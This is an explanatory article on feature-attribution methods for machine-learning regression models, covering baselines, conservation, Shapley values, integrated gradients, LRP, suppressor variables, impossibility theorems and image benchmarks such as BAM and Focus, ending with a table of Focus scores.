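# Attribution benchmarks for regression: why they are scarce and how explanation methods are judged without them

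## What attribution methods compute and what a benchmark needs

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each input feature (such as a pixel, a column of a table, or the temperature at one point on a map) contributed to it. Engineers use the scores to debug models, and scientists use them to look for relationships in their data. Checking the scores is harder than computing them because it requires a case where the correct contributions are already known. Researchers who work with regression models, which predict numbers, report that such cases are very hard to find.

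An example from climate science shows why attribution methods are hard to judge without a benchmark. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, consider a neural network that predicts a region's climate from a global map of sea surface temperatures. If the network predicts rainfall, an attribution method can produce a heatmap with red over the patches of sea that raised the prediction and blue over those that lowered it. A climate scientist can check the heatmap against what she knows about El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, but nobody has the correct heatmap to compare it with. If the heatmap looks odd, the network may have learned something wrong, the method may have misrepresented a sound network, or the odd pattern may be real and her expectations wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic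 Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

### Contribution, sensitivity and the baseline

A classification model picks a category, such as "cat" for a photograph, while a regression model predicts a quantity, usually with a unit, such as millimetres of rain or minutes of delay. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out that an explanation of a classifier can start from a natural zero, the decision boundary between the classes. Regression models have no such boundary. Their users also want the explanation in the unit of the prediction, such as a price broken down into dollar amounts.

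A small function makes the vocabulary concrete:

$$f(a,b) = 2a + b^2, \qquad a = 3,\ b = 2.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ could represent the number of degrees by which two patches of sea exceed their normal temperature, and $f$ the extra rain in millimetres. The prediction is 10, and it would be 0 if both features were zero. The true contributions are 6 from $a$ and 4 from $b$. There is little room for dispute because $f$ is *additively separable*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one feature, and because each term is zero when its feature is zero.

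*Sensitivity* is how much the prediction would change if a feature changed slightly, as measured by the derivative. The derivative is 2 for $a$ and $2b = 4$ for $b$, so $b$ ranks first by sensitivity, while $a$ ranks first by contribution. The units also differ, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) stress in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Here, sensitivity is in millimetres per degree and contribution is in millimetres.

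Both quantities are valid, but they answer different questions, and using one to answer the other's question is a mistake. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. She has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$. Her next dollar should go into $x_2$, where the return is about ten times higher, but $x_1$ accounts for 105,000 of the predicted 115,000 dollars.

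A contribution is always relative to a *baseline*, an input used for comparison, such as all zeros or an average case. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline by analogy with blame, since blaming a cause means imagining the same situation without it. They use a black image for image models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the mean of the data and random draws from the training set among the other common choices. The correct answers in a benchmark also need a baseline, and *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of unit tests for attribution methods, derives its ground truth relative to one.

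The choice of baseline can change the ranking of the features. Moving the baseline of $f$ from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ changes the contributions to 2 and 4, so $b$ now ranks first. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with the product $x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where two baselines give different attributions, each correct for its own baseline. From $(0,0)$, integrated gradients (defined below) assigns one half to each feature. From $(1,0)$, it assigns everything to $x_2$, the only feature that differs from the baseline.

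A baseline is an input, but in regression people often have an output in mind instead, as when they ask why a flat costs 1,200 dollars and not 1,000. The 1,000 dollars is the *reference value*. It does not determine the baseline by itself, because different inputs can produce the same output. For example, if someone asks why $f$ is 10 and not 4, the inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both produce 4. The contributions are 2 and 4 when starting from $(2,0)$, but 6 and 0 when starting from $(0,2)$.

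The terms of an additive function equal the contributions from a zero baseline only if every term is zero at zero. The terms of $f$ meet this condition, and Mamalakis and colleagues impose it in their climate benchmark. It fails for $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$, which they use to illustrate the difference between sensitivity and attribution. At the point $(0,0)$ the output is 1, and they credit all of it to $X_2$ because $\cos(0) = 1$. A method that compares the input with a zero baseline would assign zero to both features, because the input is the baseline.

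*Conservation* is the property that the attributions add up to the prediction, or to its difference from the baseline prediction:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $x$ is the input, $x'$ the baseline and $R_i$ the score of feature $i$. The literature has several names for it, among them completeness, efficiency, summation to delta and local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues note that it matters most when people use the model's output as a number and not just to pick the top label, and their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums. It is easy to lose in practice. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), warn that routine steps such as normalising the data can take the explanation off the original scale.

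### Seven methods on one function

Five common methods need only $f$, the input and in most cases a baseline. With the baseline at zero they return the following.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Input times gradient | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 4 | 10 |

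The **gradient** is the sensitivity, $R_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$. It is easy to obtain because every neural-network library already computes it, and people often read it as a measure of importance. But it reverses the order here, and it can also miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2. At $x=2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient for $x$ is zero, even though $x$ is the only feature and accounts for the whole increase.

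**Input times gradient** multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

This restores the unit of the output. It also gives the right number for $a$, whose term is a straight line. For $b$, it multiplies the slope at $b=2$, which is 4, by the whole distance from zero, although the curve is much flatter near zero. It therefore attributes 8 to $b$ instead of the correct 4, and the attributions add up to 14 for a prediction of 10.

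**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Along that line the slope in $b$ rises evenly from 0 to 4, so its average is 2. Multiplying that average by the distance, which is also 2, gives a contribution of 4. Conservation holds for any function smooth enough to integrate, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

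**Occlusion** sets one feature to its baseline value, usually zero, and records how far the prediction falls:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

Without $a$ the prediction drops from 10 to 4, and without $b$ it drops to 6, so occlusion assigns 6 to $a$ and 4 to $b$. These scores add up to the prediction because the two features do not interact. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion assigns 1 to each and the scores add up to twice the prediction.

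**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. They repeat the removal test in every possible context:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big].$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and $x_S$ is the input with every feature outside $S$ at its baseline value. For $f$, adding $a$ raises the prediction by 6 whether or not $b$ is already there, so the average is 6. Lundberg and Lee built the widely used SHAP software on this idea. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), they showed that game theory guarantees a unique solution for a class of additive explanations. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features, and Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at 15 to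 20 features, beyond which programs generally have to approximate.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both produce attributions that sum to the change in output from the baseline. They agree on $f$ but can disagree on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients credits the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley calculation assigns one half to each input. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", so a benchmark that uses a function with interacting features may have no single agreed attribution to test against.

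The two remaining methods have no row in the table because their answers depend on more than $f$.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the prediction and works backwards through the network. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons below it, in proportion to what they fed in:

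$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j^{(l+1)}.$$

Here $l$ numbers the layers, $z_{ij}$ is the signal from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the total that $j$ receives, including its constant offset, or bias. A small network can compute $f$ exactly with one hidden unit that carries $a$, another that squares $b$, and an output that adds twice the first to the second. LRP correctly splits this network's output of 10 into 6 and 4 and passes each part down to its input. But a ReLU network can only approximate $b^2$ with short straight segments, and Ancona and colleagues proved that on such networks this form of LRP equals input times gradient. If the approximation closely matches both the value and the slope of $b^2$, LRP therefore returns about 6 and 8, and the biases account for the remaining −4. Two networks that make nearly identical predictions thus receive different explanations.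 Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for this reason.

**LIME** treats the model as a black box. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the method learns a simple, readable model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) sums up the usual recipe: sample inputs near the one in question, record the model's predictions for them, fit a sparse linear model, and read its coefficients as importance. Leaving aside the preference for few features, the fit minimises

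$$\sum_k \pi_k\Big(f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2,$$

where the $z_k$ are the sampled neighbours, the weights $\pi_k$ favour those closest to the input, and the coefficients $w_i$ are the explanation. What comes out depends on what counts as a neighbour. If the samples scatter evenly around $(3,2)$, the coefficients are 2 and 4, which are sensitivities. If each neighbour instead switches a feature fully on or back to zero, and $z_{k,i}$ records only on or off, they are 6 and 4. Islam and colleagues add that common LIME software standardises the feature values first, which loses their original proportions. And because the samples are random, a second run can return somewhat different numbers.

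Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP give different results for $f$ only because of the squared term. They all assign 6 to the linear term $2a$, and Ancona and colleagues proved that the four methods agree whenever the whole model is linear. A benchmark built on a linear function could still detect the gradient's error, since the gradient returns 2 where the contribution is 6. But the other four methods would all pass, so the benchmark could not show which of them to use.

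### Correct labels and correct contributions

Standard machine learning benchmarks such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs of objects) supply correct labels, which researchers use to test whether a model predicts well. Researchers have also used these datasets to judge explanations, mostly by looking at the heatmaps. If a model classifies a photograph as "cat" and the heatmap highlights the ears, the explanation seems right. Mamalakis and colleagues object that this doesn't prove the network used the ears. The heatmap is *plausible* (it looks reasonable to a person) but may not be *faithful* (an accurate reflection of what the model does).

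They call a dataset an *attribution benchmark dataset* if it also supplies the correct contributions. The function behind it must be nonlinear, and it must be possible to derive each feature's contribution objectively. The function $f$ meets both requirements. Anyone can draw random values of $a$ and $b$, compute the output, train a network on the results and compare its heatmaps with $2a$ and $b^2$.

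That comparison is imperfect because the values $2a$ and $b^2$ describe the function that generated the data, while the method under test explains the network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same distinction between two kinds of ground truth. *Data-level ground truth* consists of contributions derived from the function that generated the data, and *model-level ground truth* consists of contributions derived from what the trained model computes.

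Data-level and model-level attributions can disagree completely. If a third feature $c$ happens to equal $b$ in every training example, a network that computes $2a + c^2$ predicts perfectly. At the data level $b$ contributes 4 and $c$ contributes nothing, but at the model level $c$ contributes the 4 and $b$ contributes nothing. A data-level benchmark would mark a method wrong for attributing the 4 to $c$, even though that attribution describes the network faithfully. A similar mismatch occurs with a *suppressor variable*, a feature that is unrelated to the target but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature.

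Miró-Nicolau and colleagues work at the model level, and so, in principle, does *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026). It calls ground truth in real datasets ill-defined because a correct explanation depends on the trained network's internal logic, which nobody knows in advance. Mamalakis and colleagues derive their ground truth at the data level. To try to close the gap between data and model, they generate so many training examples that the network matches the known function almost exactly, and they say the comparison is fair only when it does.

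Their 2022 journal paper also contains the clearest early statement of the complaint about regression. In the introduction, they write that "benchmark datasets that refer to regression problems are very rare", and call this a problem because many questions in geoscience suit regression better than classification. Read literally, the claim is too broad, because it includes ordinary benchmarks, and regression datasets with correct labels are fairly common. They are more careful in the conclusion, where they write that applicable *attribution* benchmarks "are rarely available, especially for regression problems".

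Islam and colleagues, who wanted to explain predictions of flight delays, repeated the claim in October 2025. By then they could name several toolkits for testing explanations, some with synthetic ground truth, but they still found "a notable scarcity" of synthetic datasets with ground truth for regression. In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that covers images, tables and time series, but it defines the model to be explained as a classifier.

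## Why ground truth for regression is hard to define and to collect

Benchmarks for regression are scarce partly because people cannot label contributions by hand, and partly because researchers do not agree on what the correct contributions are for many regression models. Some of this disagreement would remain even if they knew everything about the model and its data.

### A reference value in place of a decision boundary

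Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user has to choose a reference value against which to explain a regression model's prediction, because the model has no decision boundary to serve as the point of comparison.

Their example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. Two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the function to explain is

$$y = \max(P_1, P_2) = 1{,}100.$$

With a reference value of 0, Shapley values divide the whole price between the bidders. The first bidder adds 1,100 if she arrives first and 200 if the other bidder is already there, for an average of 650. The second bidder adds 900 if he arrives first and nothing otherwise, for an average of 450.

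Now suppose the seller has set a base price of 1,000 and wants to know which bidder is responsible for the extra 100. One solution that Letzgus and colleagues discuss is to explain $\max(0, y - 1{,}000)$ instead of $y$. The first bidder now adds 100 in either order and the second adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 100 and 0. The second bidder's share has fallen from 41% to zero, although the bids and the price are unchanged.

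Shrinking the original numbers until they add up to 100, instead of doing this calculation, gives about 59 and 41. These numbers satisfy conservation, but they credit 41 to a bidder who would not have paid the base price. Turning the problem into classification, by explaining why the price exceeded 1,000, also fails because an explanation of a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how far the price was above the threshold. For example, $P$ and $P^2/1{,}000$ cross 1,000 at the same point, but at $P = 1{,}100$ the first is 100 above the threshold and the second is 210 above it.

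The amounts matter because they have a unit. Letzgus and colleagues note that benchmarks for explanations usually consider only which features are most relevant, or their order. On such a benchmark, 1,099 and 1 for the auction would score the same as 650 and 450, since the first bidder ranks first in both. If someone will act on the dollar amounts, the benchmark also has to check size and sign, which requires a correct number for every feature.

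The reference value also visibly changes the explanations of large models. Letzgus and colleagues explained a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, nearly every facial feature counted as evidence of age relative to a reference of 10 years, but mainly the area around the eyes did relative to 80 years. They also trained two networks to predict the energy that holds a molecule together, one with a reference of zero and one with a reference based on the average energy per atom. The two were about equally accurate, but the first network's heatmaps attributed most of the energy to the atoms, and only the second's clearly showed the differences between weak and strong chemical bonds.

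Letzgus and colleagues had no correct attributions to test their own techniques against. On five small datasets, with 4 to 13 features each, they used Shapley values instead, which they describe only as a "putative reference explanation". Their best adaptation of LRP had an error more than 22% lower than simple rescaling. This is good evidence that a fast method can approximate Shapley values, but it doesn't show that the Shapley values were correct.

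### The baseline changes the numbers

The correct attributions also depend on the baseline, even for a simple additive function. For $f = 2a + b^2$ at $(a,b) = (3,2)$, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ changes the contribution of $a$ from 6 to $2(3-1) = 4$ and that of $b$ from 4 to $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, make the same point about linear models, where the answer seems too obvious to need a baseline. Most people would say that a feature with weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. The full expression is

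$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i'),$$

and the obvious answer is the special case in which the baseline $x_i'$ is zero. They conclude that attribution without a baseline is an ill-defined task, whatever the model.

They demonstrated this with a network that receives a map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global average temperature with natural fluctuations such as El Niño filtered out. The data came from 80 climate model runs covering 1850 to 2100. The network predicted 15.4°C for one simulated map of 2022, and they explained that prediction using four different baselines.

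| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

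The Himalayas are among the most important regions for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not for explaining why the planet isn't at 0°C. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, produced almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. The choice of baseline therefore mattered far more in this experiment than which of the two methods was used.

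A baseline of zero is still a choice. A map of zeros in Celsius represents different temperatures from a map of zeros in Fahrenheit. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that if the programmer standardises the inputs, as is common, zero stands for the average state. Input times gradient and the standard form of LRP always use a baseline of zero, so their users may be choosing a baseline without knowing it. Baselines matter for classifiers too, but Mamalakis and colleagues think one uninformative baseline should be enough there, because the classes already define the comparison.

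A benchmark can settle the choice of baseline by stating one and supplying the contributions that follow from it, but the comparison is then fair only to methods that use the same baseline. The choice also affects tests that delete features and measure how the prediction changes, because deleting a feature means replacing it with another value.

### Interactions have no unique division

Even with an agreed baseline of zero, the correct attribution can be undefined. For example, the function $f(a,b) = ab$ has an output of 6 at the point $(2,3)$. If $a$ and $b$ are the sides of a rectangle in metres, an attribution must divide its area of 6 square metres between length and width, but the function and the baseline don't determine how.

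Occlusion gives each side 6, so it counts the whole area twice. The Shapley values are 3 and 3, because the side that comes second adds all 6 and each side comes second in one of the two orders. Integrated gradients also gives 3 and 3. Each result follows correctly from its method's definition. The equal split comes from giving both orders the same weight, which the function does not require.

Another option is to report the joint effect separately instead of assigning it to single features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the Shapley residual, a quantity that captures what single-feature scores miss. For the model $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$, this is the effect of the product term. Reporting it separately arguably describes the function more accurately, but a benchmark built on the residual could not grade the many methods that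 return one number per feature.

Higgs and colleagues note that integrated gradients and SHAP are guaranteed to agree only when the model is additive. A regression benchmark built from additive functions therefore has contributions that both methods agree on once the baseline is fixed, but it leaves out the interactions common in many of the systems that people want to explain.

### Suppressor variables

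With a product, the dispute is over how to divide the credit. With a suppressor variable, it is over whether a feature should get any. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. Their target has two classes, but the example works the same way with a number. An instrument measures a signal $z$ and picks up noise $\eta$ along the way, while another instrument measures only the noise:

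$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad y = z = x_1 - x_2.$$

On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $y$ because it contains only noise unrelated to the signal, but a model that subtracts it from $x_1$ predicts $y$ perfectly. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe how this could happen in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a good model may still need age to interpret the reading, because normal blood pressure varies with age.

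Suppose the signal is 5 and the noise is 3. Then $x_1 = 8$, $x_2 = 3$ and the prediction is 5. The question of how much $x_2$ contributed has at least three defensible answers.

The most direct answer is −3. The model is linear, so integrated gradients, occlusion, LRP and Shapley values with a zero baseline all return 8 and −3.

Another answer is 0, because $x_2$ carries no information about the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as a statistical dependency between the feature and the target. Wilming and colleagues found that most of the common methods violate this definition. The *pattern* method satisfies it by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In this example the output is the pure signal, which is uncorrelated with the noise, so $x_2$ gets zero.

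The remaining answer, a positive one, comes from a different version of Shapley values. The *interventional* version replaces an absent feature with its baseline value regardless of the other features, while the *conditional* version uses its expected value given the features that are present. Suppose that signal and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero, and equally variable. Someone who sees only $x_1 = 8$ would guess that half of it is signal and expect a prediction of 4. Learning that $x_2 = 3$ raises the expected prediction by 1, to 5. Learning $x_2$ before $x_1$ doesn't change the expected prediction. The average contribution of $x_2$ over the two orders is 0.5, so the conditional Shapley values are 4.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

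Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature with no statistical association with the target should get no credit, because crediting it can mislead people who use the explanation. A doctor who sees that a model gives weight to something unrelated to the disease may reject a model that works well. An auditor who finds weight on a protected attribute such as gender may conclude that the model discriminates, when it is only removing the effect of gender from another measurement. A scientist looking for new risk factors would be investigating a feature unrelated to the disease.

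The argument for attributing −3 to $x_2$ is that it describes the model. If the second instrument fails and reads 0, the prediction jumps from 5 to 8, and an engineer would want to know about that dependence. Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ in any meaningful sense. If the noise changed, both instruments would register it and the prediction would stay at 5. Both sides are right, but one considers a change to a single input and the other a change to the noise that both instruments record.

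The statistical definition identifies which features should get zero attribution in a regression benchmark, but not how much the others should get. Read strictly, it also excludes features that are associated with the target only in combination. If $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips with values of 1 or −1 and the target is $ab$, neither feature alone is associated with the target, although together they determine it. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a set of image benchmarks that penalise explanations for crediting suppressors, uses a broader definition that also includes features associated with the target by construction.

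### True to the data or true to the model

The argument about suppressors is part of a wider disagreement over whether ground truth should come from the data or from the model. The same disagreement arises for the network that learned $2a + c^2$ because $c$ always equalled $b$ in its training data. The interventional version gives $b$ no credit because the network ignores it, while the conditional version splits the credit equally between $b$ and $c$ because they carry the same information.

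*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and reports that some researchers welcome credit for a feature the model never uses, while others find it paradoxical. An auditor might want such credit if, for example, a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses a postcode that reveals it. Each version also has a technical drawback. The conditional one requires a further model of how the features depend on one another, while the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of features that may never occur. Sarpong and Commey cite one group that recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose, and another that rejects it for risk management because it can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

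*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real applications to argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. This seems correct, but it means a benchmark cannot be neutral, because a method that passes a data-level test may rightly fail a model-level one.

Defining ground truth at the data level creates a further problem, because many models can fit the same data equally well. If $b$ and $c$ are always equal, training could produce $2a + b^2$, $2a + c^2$ or a mixture such as $2a + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$, but the data-level contributions are correct for only one of these models. *XAI-Units* gives this as the reason to trust data-derived contributions only for models built by hand to compute the known function. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem in their images, where a model could be just as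 correct using only some of the planted pixels.

Haufe and colleagues point out that the same model weights can play different roles in different data. The weights in $x_1 - x_2$ cancel noise when the two features share it, but combine two separate pieces of information when the features are independent. A benchmark based only on the model would miss this difference and assign identical contributions in both cases.

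In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) also consider models that fit equally well. They prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by their overall importance in a model can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Two equally good models can rank correlated features $b$ and $c$ in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, but a stable one must stay the same, and a complete one cannot avoid the conflict by tying $b$ and $c$. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

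Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated, so either one can come out as the main reason for a refusal, depending on the random seed used in training. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models makes the ranking stable but means reporting ties. The theorem doesn't imply that attributions for one particular model are wrong, so a benchmark can still have correct answers if it tests only attributions for one fixed model.

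### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The best-known negative result comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers every method that satisfies both completeness, another name for conservation, and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

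Two functions of a single feature show why the theorem holds:

$$g(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ are both 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, conservation requires any complete method to assign 1 to $x$ in both cases. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $g$ is $+1$ and the slope of $h$ is $-1$. Reading the positive score as advice to increase $x$ would therefore be right for $g$ and wrong for $h$, and we can't tell from the score which function it came from.

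The theorem extends this to many features and to any pair of local behaviours. For every such pair, two models can each show one of the behaviours near the input and still receive the same score. A test that uses only the score to detect one of the behaviours therefore cannot have a true positive rate higher than its false positive rate in the worst case over possible models. The proof requires the models to be flexible enough to change their behaviour away from the input, as neural networks are, and the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

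Worst cases need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, only one of which had a numerical target (the age of abalone, a shellfish). They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

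A team studying clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion made no difference to patient survival, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that this inference is invalid in general. Their theorem is about sensitivity, however, while Shapley values measure contributions. In the example, the correct contribution of $x$ is 1 for both functions. The theorem rules out using contributions to answer questions about small changes, but it does not show that contributions are meaningless or untestable. It would be a mistake to grade SHAP against a ground truth made of slopes.

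Bilodeau and colleagues state several other limits to their result. It does not apply to linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Users can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check with high reliability whether a model with a limited slope responds to any of ten features.

The two properties in the theorem even help with building benchmarks. Suppose that the function is additively separable, $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Linearity means that each feature's score depends only on its own term, and completeness then fixes the score at

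$$R_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i').$$

Every complete and linear method must return this value, so these methods have a single correct answer on additive functions. Completeness and linearity also make them unreliable guides to local behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues also review earlier, narrower theorems. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a complete attribution for a piecewise linear model cannot depend on the weights alone. Fokkema and colleagues proved that attributions that vary smoothly with the input can fail to show people near a decision boundary which way to change their features. Neither result prevents someone from specifying a function, a model and a baseline and calculating the contributions.

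### Why people cannot label contributions

Practical obstacles would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. Research on explanations developed around classification, especially image recognition. Letzgus and colleagues report that people explaining regression models mostly used classification methods unchanged or converted the problem into classes. Age prediction is a typical case, where researchers often sort faces into age groups.

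Images also offer a substitute for ground truth that is easy to collect. A person can outline a cat in a few seconds, and a benchmark can then check whether the heatmap falls inside the outline. People mostly agree on such outlines, which record only whether each pixel is inside or outside, with no amount, sign or baseline.

The network in *Carefully choose the baseline* has 10,512 inputs, one for each cell of the temperature map. Ground truth for its prediction of 15.4°C would be 10,512 signed numbers in degrees, with a new set for each baseline. No climate scientist could say how many hundredths of a degree a particular cell in the North Pacific contributed. Neighbouring cells also have similar temperatures, so equally good networks could distribute the credit among them differently.

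Experts can still judge whether a map looks physically reasonable, but Higgs and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective and that experts can disagree. They instead used a simple three-variable model of chaotic motion whose equations they knew exactly. Even then, they calculated a separate set of reference values for each of three families of methods, arguing that "no single true explanation exists".

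## Benchmarks with planted answers for images and classification

People can't label contributions by hand, but researchers can build datasets with known answers. For classification, they decide which part of the input determines the class, train a model on the resulting data, and check whether a method's heatmap highlights that part. The main difficulty is making sure that the trained model uses the part they planted.

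### Pasted objects, mosaics and questions

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset called BAM by cutting objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasting them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. The dataset has 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. Each image has an object label and a scene label, so Yang and Kim could train an object classifier and a scene classifier on the same images. A pasted dog should strongly affect the object classifier's output but barely affect the scene classifier's, because dogs appear equally often in every scene.

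They checked this before testing any attribution method. Removing the objects cut the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. The scene classifier was slightly more accurate without the objects (95.5%) than with them (94.0%).

These checks show that the dog matters more to one model than to the other, but not how much it matters to either, so Yang and Kim's metrics are all comparisons. One is the difference between the two classifiers' average attribution to the object. For another, they used only the scene classifier and counted how often the object receives less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. For the last, they computed a dog-shaped patch that leaves a classifier's output almost unchanged, and counted how often adding it changes the attribution of that region by less than 10%.

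Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image network, did well on all three metrics. The plain gradient did well with the covered scenes and the ineffective patch, but it barely distinguished between the two classifiers. Most of the other methods, including integrated gradients, gave the ineffective dog much more attribution in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim suspect that this comes from the common practice of multiplying scores by the input, which makes conspicuous parts of the image stand out in the heatmap too.

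The *Focus* score needs no specially trained models. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from a target class, such as cats, and two from other classes. They then ask the method to explain the score for "cat" and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on the cat pictures:

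$$F = \frac{R(\text{cat}_1) + R(\text{cat}_2)}{R(\text{whole mosaic})},$$

where $R$ is the sum of the positive attributions in a region. A random heatmap scores 0.5 on average because the cats fill half of the mosaic. As a check, Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 on a trained network and 0.49 on the same network with random weights.

Arias-Duart and colleagues tested six methods on 12 combinations of network and dataset, except for LIME, which they tested on only six because it is slow. Of the methods in the table, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

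| Method | Lowest mean Focus | Highest mean Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

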